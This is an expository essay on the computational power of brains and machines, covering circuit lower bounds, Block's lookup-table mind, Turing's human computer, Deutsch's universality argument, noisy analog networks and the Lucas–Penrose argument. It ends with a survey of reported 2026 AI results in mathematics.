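*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) also argues against inferring how the brain computes from what it can compute. It lists what a universal computer needs: unbounded memory, the ability to store data and instructions, and the ability to let the instructions control the computation. To the extent that a brain meets these requirements, it might do so with an architecture quite unlike a digital computer's. Neuroscience would then have to determine whether the brain's memory is separate from its processors.

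The ant and the jay are good evidence that brains store values and use them later, but weaker evidence about how. Circulating activity is a plausible store for a foraging trip but a less plausible one for food hidden weeks ago, for which synapses or molecules are the remaining candidates. How brains store values matters for Block's problem, because "the same brain with more memory" has a clear meaning if memory is separable. But the carry rule predicts a person's sums however the brain stores the digits.

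### What results about growing inputs leave open

Someone who prefers the circuit model can accept all this and still object to using complexity theory in arguments about the brain. Classes such as P and TC0 are defined by what happens as inputs grow without limit. If we replace every circuit in a family that handles inputs of up to a million bits with an absurdly large one, the family stays in the same classes. A proof that some problem lies outside TC0 therefore has no consequence, by itself, for inputs of 1,000 bits or any other single length, and a brain only receives inputs up to some maximum length.

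Growth rates can be misleading. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) compares a program that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, which counts as efficient because it is polynomial, with one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps, which counts as inefficient because it is exponential. For an input of length 2, the polynomial program takes about 10³⁰¹⁰ steps. The exponential program takes fewer than a million steps until the input is over a billion symbols long. Aaronson still defends the distinction because polynomial programs have usually turned out to be fast in practice and exponential ones slow, but this is only a good rule of thumb.

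A circuit can perform any task with inputs of a fixed length, since it can contain a lookup table. Stockmeyer and Meyer make the same point about finite automata in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic* (2002). An automaton with the answers to a finite problem built into its states can answer as soon as it has read the input. Any measure of a finite problem's difficulty therefore has to include the size of the device as well as its running time.

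These objections are correct, and they apply to any argument that infers a limit on human brains directly from a complexity class. Establishing such a limit requires a bound with specific numbers.

### Bounds that hold at a fixed size

In 1949, Claude Shannon used a counting argument, which Arora and Barak also use, to show that some functions need very large circuits. For example, there are 2⁵⁶ strings of 56 bits, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. A function can assign yes or no to each string, so there are 2 to the power of 2⁵⁶ functions on these strings.

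We can specify a circuit with 10¹⁵ two-input gates by stating what each gate computes and where its two inputs come from, which takes about 104 bits per gate. The order in which we list the gates doesn't matter, and allowing for this reduces the figure to about 55 bits per gate. The whole circuit then takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits, so there are at most about 2 to the power of 5.5 × 10¹⁶ different circuits. The number of functions of 56 bits is so much larger that almost all of them need more than 10¹⁵ gates. Stockmeyer and Meyer show that, for large n, the hardest functions of n bits need close to 2ⁿ/n gates, and at 56 bits this formula comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁵.

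If a brain has at most 10¹⁵ synapses and each does about as much as a gate, a brain that passes its input through each synapse once cannot compute most functions of 56 bits, the length of seven typed characters. Having ten times as many synapses would raise that limit by only about three bits. Even a circuit of 2.2 × 10²⁶ gates, the upper figure for the number of wires in a brain unrolled over seventy years, could not compute most functions of about 95 bits.

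But Shannon's argument doesn't identify any specific hard function. The complexity theorist Pavel Hrubeš notes that it is very difficult to prove that a specific function is hard, even though it is easy to prove that hard functions exist. Stockmeyer and Meyer reported in 2002 that for problems in NP, whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, the best lower bounds were around 3n gates for n input bits, or 168 gates for 56 bits. So nearly every function is too complex for the brain to compute, but we can't infer that any particular task people would like to do is one of them, and any task that a short, fast program can perform certainly isn't.

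Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that one specific problem requires an enormous circuit. The problem is to decide whether a given sentence about whole numbers and finite sets of them is true. An example is "for every finite set there is a number that is not in it", which is true. Their language has 63 symbols, each coded in six bits, so a sentence of 610 symbols takes 3,660 bits. Any circuit that correctly decides all sentences of this length has more than 10¹²⁵ gates. They estimated that the known universe could hold at most 10¹²⁵ tightly packed protons.

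Guessing doesn't avoid the problem, because a circuit that uses random bits and must be right with probability at least two thirds needs 10¹²⁵ gates once the sentences reach 614 symbols. A logician might still settle many individual sentences, since the bound applies only to devices that can handle all of them.

This example shows why Turing machines alone are not enough to settle the question. Büchi and Elgot had shown by 1961 that a single program can decide every sentence of this kind, whatever its length, so the problem is solvable in the sense used in computability theory. But the circuit bound shows that no brain or computer will ever be able to decide all of these sentences, even if they are limited to the length of a short paragraph.

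### A mind made of a lookup table

In a 1981 paper, Block describes a machine that holds a conversation using only a table. He starts with all the strings of sentences that people could type within an hour, which are finite in number. A large team of programmers fills the table with every string that reads as a conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a string that begins with the whole conversation so far and types the next sentence in that string.

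The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

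Such a table could not physically exist. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That reply is fair for his purpose, but it doesn't support the idea that a real brain might work this way.

Aaronson instead uses the same table to answer Roger Penrose's Gödel-based arguments and any others from computability theory that a machine must fail the Turing test. He allows a generous 10²⁰ bits for any conversation that people need to judge each other conscious. The table of possible conversations is then finite, so a finite automaton could use it to pass the test. Anyone who claims that machines can't pass would have to argue that they need impossible resources, for example that the size of any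 successful program grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this and little hope of proving it.

Size and running time can also distinguish a lookup table from a system that thinks. The table is fast but gigantic. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes this as replacing time with space, since someone did all the work beforehand and stored it. A program small enough to exist has to produce its replies in some other way. Aaronson reports a reply from Levesque and others that, to explain how the program could be so compact, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. He finds this very interesting but doesn't commit to the view that efficiency makes a system sentient.

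Block had already considered a version of this proposal, based on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. He argued that if intelligent systems have to avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, because human thought might only postpone it for long enough to be useful. But if postponing it is enough, a compressed version of his machine might qualify too. He also imagined a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body. The amount of calculation would not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, yet he thought the computer would not be intelligent. Many readers will not share that intuition, since the calculation would reproduce everything the person's brain does.

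A brain with 10¹⁵ synapses can't store a table of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, whether or not such a table would count as intelligent. People do use small tables, for instance when they know by heart that 8 and 5 make 13. The brain's finite size is evidence that it relies more on compact procedures than on stored answers. But it doesn't show that those procedures work on inputs of every length, because a 64-bit adder is also compact and only works on numbers up to 64 bits.

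### Choosing a model for a question

A simple way to choose between a circuit and a program is to check whether the claim also covers longer inputs. What a brain does with one glance at a picture is best modelled as a circuit, because the amount of input and the time are both fixed. But if the claim is that someone can add, a program is the better model, since the claim covers numbers of any length.

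| Question about a brain | Model to use | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Can it recognise a word in half a second? | Circuit | The number of gates, and a depth of about 50 at 10 milliseconds a step |
| How do past events affect its response to the next one? | Finite automaton | Its current state, and how each input changes that state |
| What will a person do with a longer sum than any before? | Program, as in a Turing machine | The rule, and then the limits of memory and attention |
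| Would more time or more memory help? | Program, as in a Turing machine | Whether the procedure can make use of them |
| Is a task too big for any brain? | Circuit for a stated input length | A proved minimum number of gates, compared with the size of a brain |

Arguments from complexity theory most often go wrong on the point in the last row. To show that brains cannot do a task because it lies outside some complexity class, one needs the input length at which the required circuit becomes larger than a brain. For Stockmeyer and Meyer's sentences, 610 symbols is more than enough. For most other problems nobody has such a number, so a theorem that places them outside the class is only evidence about how their difficulty grows.

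## A person with pen and paper, and the claim that human minds are universal

People who have to add numbers too long to remember usually write them down. Turing built this habit into his model of computation. When he wrote *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and the Turing machine is a simplified description of that person at work.

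### Turing's human computer

Turing imagines a person calculating on squared paper, as in a child's arithmetic book, and removes everything the calculation doesn't need. A single row of squares is enough, so the paper becomes a tape. The person uses a finite number of symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look almost the same. The person can also take in only a few squares at a time. For example, Turing notes that we can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

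The number of states of mind is finite for a similar reason. If there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. The current state of mind and the symbols in view determine what the person does next. In one step, the person can change one symbol or look at a nearby square, and can enter a new state of mind. Turing gives his machine one internal state for each state of mind, so it can do the same calculation.

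"State of mind" is a vague term, so Turing also gives a version of the argument without it. Suppose the person does a single step, writes a note explaining how to continue, then forgets the calculation. The note and the tape together have to contain everything the person needs to carry on. A different person could use them to do the next step, so the calculation doesn't depend on anything private in the first person's mind.

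The same paper introduces the universal machine, which reads the rules of another machine, coded as a string of symbols on its tape, and emulates that machine. For a four-state machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately, the code is a 47-digit number. A person can also do the universal machine's job, with little skill. In 1962 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, so its table has at most 28 rules. Anyone who can follow those rules can run any program, given a suitable encoding and unlimited paper and time.

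According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Turing argued that his machines can do anything a human being could do "when carrying out a definite method". His argument leaves out much of what people do. It doesn't explain how someone invents a method, and it doesn't apply to recognising a face, since nobody does that by following written rules.

### With and without paper

People who argue that human minds are universal often mix up three systems: a brain on its own, a person with paper, and a person with paper and unlimited time. A brain on its own has finitely many states. In arithmetic, its limit is usually working memory, the small amount of information people can keep in mind while using it. Many people can multiply 7 by 46 in their heads, but hardly anyone can multiply two 20-digit numbers that way.

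Multiplying two 20-digit numbers on paper by the school method takes 400 one-digit multiplications and about as many additions. At ten seconds each, that is a little over two hours' work. But a person's lifetime is limited, and working eight hours a day for 50 years leaves time for only about 53 million such operations. If the person writes one symbol per operation, they fill at most 53 million squares, so a machine with a finite tape could do everything the person does in a working life.

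The school method of multiplying two numbers with a million digits each takes a trillion one-digit multiplications. A person who took ten seconds over each would need about 300,000 years without a break. A laptop that does three billion a second would finish in under six minutes. A faster method that Anatoly Karatsuba found in 1960 needs only about 3.5 billion one-digit multiplications, which would take a person about 1,100 years, not counting the additions.

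Only a person who had unlimited paper and time and never made a mistake could finish every calculation that a Turing machine can. Such a person is an idealization, like Chomsky's ideal speaker.

### Whether an intelligent machine has to be Turing-complete

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) write in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* that people can think and talk about algorithms without obvious limits, though they may need pencil and paper to apply them. They argue that because people can describe Turing-complete systems, people are themselves Turing-complete "in practical terms", whether or not the unaided brain is. They conclude from this that an intelligent machine needs a Turing-complete model of computation, so that it can represent any algorithm in a fixed length.

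Their example is a machine that has to store a sequence of symbols and repeat it. As with palindromes, no finite automaton can do this for sequences of every length, though a lookup table might appear to if the test sequences overlap with the training sequences.

Being able to describe a system is weak evidence of being able to do what it does. Mathematicians can describe imaginary machines that solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can solve, but this doesn't prove that mathematicians can solve it. The fact that people can follow a universal machine's rules one step at a time is better evidence that human minds are universal.

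Even then, it doesn't quite follow that an intelligent machine's own memory has to be unbounded. If people become Turing-complete by using paper, a machine with a fixed internal memory might do so by using an external one, as some researchers propose for language models. The human example suggests only that an intelligent machine should be able to follow a procedure and keep notes. Mikolov and colleagues have a separate reason to want a system that can grow, because they conjecture that new units, connected to the ones that produced them, would form a useful structure for learning.

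### Deutsch's argument

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, goes further and argues that no AI could think anything that people are inherently unable to think. He explains why in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* and in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes at length. The argument has four premises:

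1. The human brain is universal, so it can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
2. All universal computers can run the same programs, so they differ only in speed and memory.
3. People can increase their own speed and memory to match those of any other thinker.
4. People can understand any explanation that exists.

The first three premises concern hardware and the fourth concerns software. Deutsch proved part of what he needs for the second premise. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he says that a universal quantum computer can perform any computation that a physical object can, and that a universal Turing machine can compute the same functions as a universal quantum computer. An AI is a physical object, so it can't compute any function that a universal Turing machine can't.

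On the fourth premise, Deutsch responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who has suggested that some of reality may be beyond what our brains can understand, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it is anything else, he thinks Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural.

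### Can a person run any program?

One critic in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* objects that people lack the infinite memory and infinite programmability of a truly universal machine. A defender replies that people can create more memory whenever they need it. This answers the memory objection well, since paper is cheap. But the critic also argues that we can't wipe and reload a brain, so some built-in structure may always constrain it. Such structure doesn't stop anyone from following written rules, but it could affect which ideas a person can grasp.

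Another problem is that people make mistakes, while Turing's human computer never does. Suppose a person gets one step in a thousand wrong, at random. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 10,000 steps it is about 1 in 22,000.

If the person does every step three times and takes the majority answer, only about three steps in a million will be wrong. The chance of a faultless run of 1,000 steps rises to 99.7%, although the work takes three times as long. With five repetitions, even a run of a million steps has about a 99% chance of being faultless. Repetition doesn't help if the person has misunderstood a rule, because they will get the same wrong answer every time. But random errors are not a strong objection to the first premise, because correcting them only makes the calculation slower.

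Time is a much more serious limit. Unrolling one second of a brain's activity into a circuit with 10-millisecond steps gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ wires between neurons. Someone who worked out the effect of one wire every ten seconds would need 3 to 30 billion years to reproduce that second.

An anonymous contributor to another online discussion, trashtester, makes a similar comparison with language models. Suppose a model performs a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model multiplied two numbers by writing out its working, it might need 1,000 tokens, and so 10¹⁵ operations, to do a single multiplication. Trashtester guesses that conscious human calculation uses the brain's hardware about as inefficiently. The ten-second estimate also suggests that conscious calculation is inefficient, since at that speed a person would need about 300,000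 years to calculate one of the model's tokens by hand.

### Speed, memory and special hardware

The second premise is correct if "the same programs" allows unlimited time and memory. A common objection is that some abilities, such as love or mathematical insight, might depend on special hardware. Deutsch answers that any such part of the brain communicates with the rest through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could replace that part, and a person born without it could have the device fitted. This assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant about the part. Deutsch bases this assumption on his view, set out in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School, that the laws of physics allow a computer with enough time and memory to imitate any physical object as finely as we like.

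Patel challenges the third premise. He doubts that people could expand their brains' memory and speed easily or without limit. Deutsch replies that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

That may become possible, but a faster computer doesn't make its user think faster. Someone who gives it a problem gets the answer without doing the intermediate thinking. To match an AI's speed of thought, the person would need an implant or something similar, and nobody knows how to build one that could do this. If the argument depends on such a device, it shows only that a heavily modified person could keep up with an AI, and unmodified people might still fall far behind.

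### Following a program without understanding it

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because following a program doesn't require understanding what it does. One contributor to *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* gives the example of the Ackermann function, whose values grow extremely fast. He says he could probably compute its value for the inputs 5 and 5 with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but that this has little to do with being able to understand the result.

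Another contributor says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, so no computation was beyond him. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it, and if he had forgotten a rule, he couldn't have worked it out again. He also mentions the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows instructions for producing Chinese replies. The person doesn't understand Chinese, even if the whole system does. In the same way, a person with a pencil might carry out an AI's program without having any of the AI's ideas.

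A person can also understand something without being able to compute it. Deutsch imagines that the laws of physics include a function f that nobody can evaluate. Physicists could not then make some predictions, but they could still study f's properties and its place in the laws. So the ability to run every program is not enough to understand everything, and some understanding does not require it.

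Deutsch's defenders accept that running programs and understanding explanations are different. alanf points out that Deutsch writes about possible levels of universality between an AI and a "universal explainer", his term for a being that can understand anything explicable. Deutsch would not need these levels if being able to run every program were enough. Similarly, J. S. Hall asks whether there is a level of ability at which a learning machine's program can improve itself without limit, and he keeps this separate from formal universality.

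This reply saves Deutsch from a confusion, but it leaves the fourth premise without support from computer science. Turing proved that one machine can run every program, but nobody has proved a similar result about explanations, or even defined them precisely enough to try. Deutsch's remaining support is his reply to Rees, which treats anything that people can't understand as inexplicable. But an explanation that involves nothing supernatural might still be too long, or have too many interacting parts, for any human to hold in mind, while a larger mind could grasp it.

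Deutsch would answer that this is a memory limit, which computers can remove. alanf similarly argues that once people know how to write a generally intelligent AI, memory and processing speed will no longer limit human understanding. A partial example is the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, in which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians understand why these cases cover every map, but nobody keeps all of them in mind. Whether this counts as understanding the proof is partly a matter of definition. If it does, the fourth premise is more plausible but weaker, because it no longer implies that people could have the same thoughts as an AI.

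*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* uses Deutsch's idea to argue that people create new explanations, while language models only remix their training data. Universality can't establish this difference, because universal hardware can run both programs that create explanations and programs that don't. Deutsch tells Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, that knowledge is the main thing a universal machine lacks. To find out what a language model can explain, we have to look at the explanations it produces.

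### Differences of kind and differences of degree

If we model both people and AIs as Turing machines, neither can compute a function that the other can't. This rules out claims such as that machines can never calculate what brains do, or that an AI could calculate something beyond any possible human procedure. In the discussion with trashtester, a contributor called vidarh uses this to defend language models, arguing that if brains and language models are both universal, calling a model a mere predictor of the next word doesn't show that it can't reason. This argument is right, but it doesn't show that any existing model does reason, since the model might not have a suitable program.

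In the circuit model, the remaining differences can be large. A person with pen and paper evaluates gates one at a time, so the time depends on the circuit's size, not its depth. At ten seconds per gate, evaluating the 4,092 gates of the PARITY circuit for 1,024 bits would take more than 11 hours. A network whose gates work in parallel and take 10 milliseconds each would need 0.3 seconds, because the circuit's depth is only 30. The person could save time by using the two-state rule instead, but for many tasks nobody knows a similar shortcut.

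Different hardware can also favour different tasks. trashtester imagines two universal computers, each a million times faster than the other at a different task. In theory either can do both tasks, but in practice anyone would choose the faster one for each. Deutsch, one of Walker's guests, gives a real example: washing machines now contain universal computers, because programming a cheap general-purpose chip costs less than designing special electronics. Pinker, another guest, replies that nobody should try to play video games on one. Deutsch agrees that graphics may always need special hardware, though he thinks it may be convenient to keep the underlying computation general.

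Deutsch accepts limits of this sort. He tells Patel that many travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. Still, the phrase "apart from speed and memory" excludes most of what people worry about when they compare themselves with AI. *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* notes that predictions of superintelligence mostly describe faster processing, greater memory and instant sharing of knowledge, and concludes that this is the same kind of thinking with better equipment. But if an AI can do in a day what would take a person 300,000 years, then for the purposes of a job, a war or a scientific career, the person can't do it.

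Differences between people raise the same issue. Patel asks whether the 21 to 24% of American adults who score at the lowest level on a literacy survey could explain quantum computing. Deutsch says that, brain damage aside, they could if they first learned much more of the culture the subject comes from. He attributes the gap to knowledge rather than hardware. Patel suspects hardware, partly because identical twins raised in different families have similar IQ scores. Deutsch answers that a correlation doesn't explain how the similarity comes about. Even if Deutsch is right, a person with a universal mind can go through life unable to read a driving licence. A gap between people and an AI could last just as long, whether it came from knowledge or hardware.

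Two leading AI researchers have disagreed about human generality in much the same way. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls brains and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines" that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. LeCun points out how bad people are at chess. A person with unlimited paper and time could play perfect chess by working through every possible game, but in an actual match even the world champion loses to a program on a phone.

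## Uncomputability arguments and the finite, noisy brain

According to two arguments, no Turing machine, and therefore no computer program, could reproduce everything a human brain does. One assumes that the continuous quantities in real neurons have infinite precision. The other starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem and assumes a mathematician who has unlimited time and makes no lasting mistakes.

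### Networks with real-valued weights

A net of on-off neurons is a finite automaton. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) instead let each neuron's activity take any value from 0 to 1. At each step, a neuron's new activity is the sum of its weighted inputs, with sums below 0 set to 0 and sums above 1 set to 1. The number of neurons and the weights are fixed, and the input arrives one bit at a time.

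What such a network can compute depends on which numbers its weights can be. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), networks with whole-number weights are essentially finite automata, while networks with rational (fractional) weights can simulate any Turing machine. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann, 1992) reports that about 1,000 neurons are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine.

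The network stores the tape in the activity of its neurons. A tape is equivalent to two stacks, one for the cells on each side of the head. In decimals, for example, the digit 1 can stand for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1, so a stack of 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.3133. To put a 0 on top, the network divides by 10 and adds 0.1, which gives 0.13133. To remove it, the network multiplies by 10 and subtracts 1. A stack of 1,000 symbols therefore needs an activity accurate to 1,000 decimal places. The theorem also allows unlimited running time, whereas *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) notes that modern networks generally run for a number of steps proportional to the length of the input.

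With arbitrary real weights, the network can do more than a Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag prove that in polynomial time such networks decide exactly the problems in P/poly, the class that Turing machines can decide in polynomial time with polynomial-length advice. The weights contain the advice, since one number with infinitely many digits can describe an entire circuit family. In the proof, a single weight lists the circuits for inputs of length 1, 2, 3 and so on in base 9, with the digit 8 in front of each circuit. Given n input bits, the network shifts the digits to the left until it has passed n eights, copies out the n-th circuit and simulates it. All the other weights can be rational.

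In exponential time, such a network can answer every yes-or-no question about bit strings, including those that no Turing machine can answer. *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (Siegelmann, 2003) presents such networks as a natural model of neural computing that goes beyond Turing machines.

### "Solving" the halting problem

Circuit families can "solve" the halting problem in the same sense, with a lookup table for each input size, as Cole Wyeth points out in his essay *Paradigms for computation*. One entry would be for a short program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and we could fill it in only if we knew whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. But the right table and the right weight both exist, whether or not anyone can work them out.

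The uncomputable answers come from an uncomputable number that the theorem assumes. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz (2007), in *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind*, credit Martin Davis with observing that irrational weights add no power if a program can compute their digits, as it can for π. To go beyond Turing machines, a brain would need a synapse whose strength happened to encode the answers to an unsolvable problem. A random strength would almost certainly be uncomputable too, but its digits would not contain those answers.

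Siegelmann and Sontag compare their weights to physical constants, such as the stiffness of a spring, which can affect a system even if nobody can measure them exactly. But they prove that the number of digits that matter grows only in proportion to the number of computation steps. A brain runs for a finite number of steps, so cutting off every weight after enough digits would not change its behaviour. Even 100 binary digits would require a synapse's strength to be stable to about one part in 10³⁰. Siegelmann and Sontag acknowledge that their work may be irrelevant to cognition if neurons are low-precision devices, although they suggest that the limits on precision might apply only to outside observers.

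### What noise does to these networks

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, let random noise disturb the network's state at every step and require the probability of a correct answer to exceed one half by some fixed margin. The network can then recognise only regular languages, so it is no more powerful than a finite automaton. This holds however small the noise is, even with unlimited time and arbitrary real weights. Roughly, noise blurs nearby states together, so a bounded range of activity can contain only finitely many distinguishable states. The theorem also covers spiking neurons that store information in the exact times of their pulses, so with noise they can no longer simulate every Turing machine.

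If noise can move the network's state only a short distance, networks keep the full power of finite automata. For every regular language, some network can recognise it without error at some level of bounded noise. Gaussian noise is more limiting because it occasionally causes large jumps. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, prove that under such noise a network cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0. Its answer for a long string can depend only on the last r symbols, for some fixed r, so it cannot recognise PARITY either.

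In the proof, each step has a probability of at least c of moving the network to a state independent of its past. The first symbol's influence therefore shrinks at least as fast as (1 − c)ʳ over r steps. If c is 1%, less than 1% of that influence is left after 500 steps.

In a brain, c could be far smaller, because noise would have to scramble every neuron in the same step to erase everything. If each of 1,000 neurons had an independent 1% chance of being scrambled, the probability of scrambling them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ per step. A network that repaired partial damage could keep a memory for longer than any lifetime. The theorem is about strings of unlimited length, so it doesn't imply that people must forget how a sentence began. It does undermine the argument that the brain is more powerful than a Turing machine, because that argument depends on digits that noise makes unreadable.

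### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns any consistent list of axioms for arithmetic that a program can generate. It shows that some true statements about arithmetic do not follow from the axioms. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used this theorem to argue that no machine can match human mathematicians. A simple version goes as follows:

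1. Suppose a Turing machine T prints exactly the statements about arithmetic that a certain mathematician can establish.
2. The mathematician is sound, meaning that everything she establishes is true, so T prints only true statements.
3. From T's program, she constructs a statement G(T), which in effect asserts that T never prints G(T).
4. If T printed G(T), it would print a falsehood. So T never prints it, and G(T) is true.
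5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning, so she can establish a statement that T never prints. This contradicts step 1.

The argument requires a mathematician who is consistent and knows it, has unlimited time and memory, and knows which machine is supposed to be equivalent to her.

Turing had already suggested that people might not be consistent. Even careful logicians have accepted contradictory axioms. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system that Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, had proposed as a foundation for arithmetic.

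Savelyev (2018), in *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, explains another problem through an imagined dialogue. An experimenter gives the mathematician T's program and tells her that it computes her output. She can assert G(T) only if she knows that T is sound, which requires knowing that the experimenter is right. Otherwise, she can establish only that if T is sound, then G(T) is true. T can print that conditional too. She might therefore be equivalent to T without being able to verify it.

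In Penrose's later version, the mathematician reasons from the assumption that T computes her. Savelyev finds an outline of this version incomplete, partly because it needs a precise definition of the mathematician. He agrees with Penrose's conclusion and offers his own proof, which requires the mathematician to be sound only on one limited kind of task. But it still assumes that she never fails at that task.

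A machine can correct its mistakes as mathematicians do, by printing a statement and later withdrawing it. This matters because a defender could say that the argument should consider only what mathematicians would accept in the end, after their corrections. The statements that such a machine never withdraws may form a set that no program could list without making mistakes. Gödel's theorem is about axioms that a program can list, so it doesn't directly apply to this set. A mathematician who corrects her errors is therefore not a clear example of something that no machine can imitate.

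A real brain establishes only finitely many theorems in its lifetime, and a program can print any finite list. An uncomputability argument therefore has to be about what a mathematician could do with unlimited time, which is an idealisation like Chomsky's notion of linguistic competence. We can write down the rule for addition and check that it gives correct sums, but nobody can write down a rule for everything a mathematician could establish, or show that such a rule would never lead to an error.

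The third step is also impossible at the scale of a brain. If T's program contained just one bit for each synapse, it would have 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits. Reading it at ten bits a second would take about 300,000 to 3 million years.

Penrose and Stuart Hameroff propose that new physics in the brain could provide the uncomputable process. Maass and Orponen's noise theorem doesn't require the rule for changing states to be computable, so even an uncomputable process would be reduced to a finite automaton if it ran in discrete steps, had a bounded set of states, and was subject to noise of the kind they describe. A quantum process might not meet these conditions, so the theorem makes Penrose's proposal harder to defend but doesn't rule it out.

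### Why the theorems misled people about AI

Many people took Gödel's theorem to imply that computers would never do creative mathematics. Wyeth argues that the theorem was correct but people pictured the wrong kind of machine. They imagined a fixed set of instructions running in a dark room, "a machine of pure contemplation". Human mathematicians learn from the world, and what they learn influences which axioms they explore. Computers can also take in large amounts of messy data and adapt to it.

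Wyeth considers whether the mistake was to think of inputs as small and simple. He finds this explanation incomplete, because a universal Turing machine already takes another machine's program as input. He thinks it matters more that logicians neglected learning, and especially algorithms that sometimes fail. A language model usually works but has no guarantee of working, and he describes it as more like a massive circuit than a Turing machine.

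This is somewhat overstated as history. Turing's 1950 paper has a section on learning machines, and Maass and Sontag trace a version of their theorem to the logician Michael Rabin's 1963 work on automata that behave randomly. Rich input also doesn't exempt a machine from Gödel's theorem, since a program with computable data built into it is still a program. But Wyeth is right that the theorem gave no reason to expect machines to be worse than people at mathematics, since mathematicians learn from the world around them and a fair comparison would let machines do the same.

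### AI results in mathematics in 2026

Wyeth thought it was too early to say that evidence had proved Lucas and Penrose wrong, though he expected it would. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An internal AI system produced the proof. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

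A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does express a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean version is therefore much better supported than the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If he is right, the result is weaker evidence of originality, but that wouldn't affect whether the proof is valid.

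The evidence for OpenAI's later results varies. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts after giving a model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that many, but not all, of the proofs have Lean versions. Mathematicians still have to assess the results. OpenAI says one agent produced nearly every paper from one prompt. But the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results.

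On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, to any number of dimensions. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. OpenAI released the model's output for both, so experts can start examining them. It has withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced of the proof before releasing it, so other experts cannot yet check it.

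The Navier–Stokes result alone is strong evidence against the prediction that machines could never do creative mathematics, but it doesn't refute Penrose's claim that human mathematical understanding is uncomputable. A Lean proof derives its conclusion from fixed axioms, so a Turing machine that generated every possible proof in turn would eventually find that proof. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns truths that the axioms can't prove. Finding a proof by computation also doesn't show how human mathematicians find theirs.

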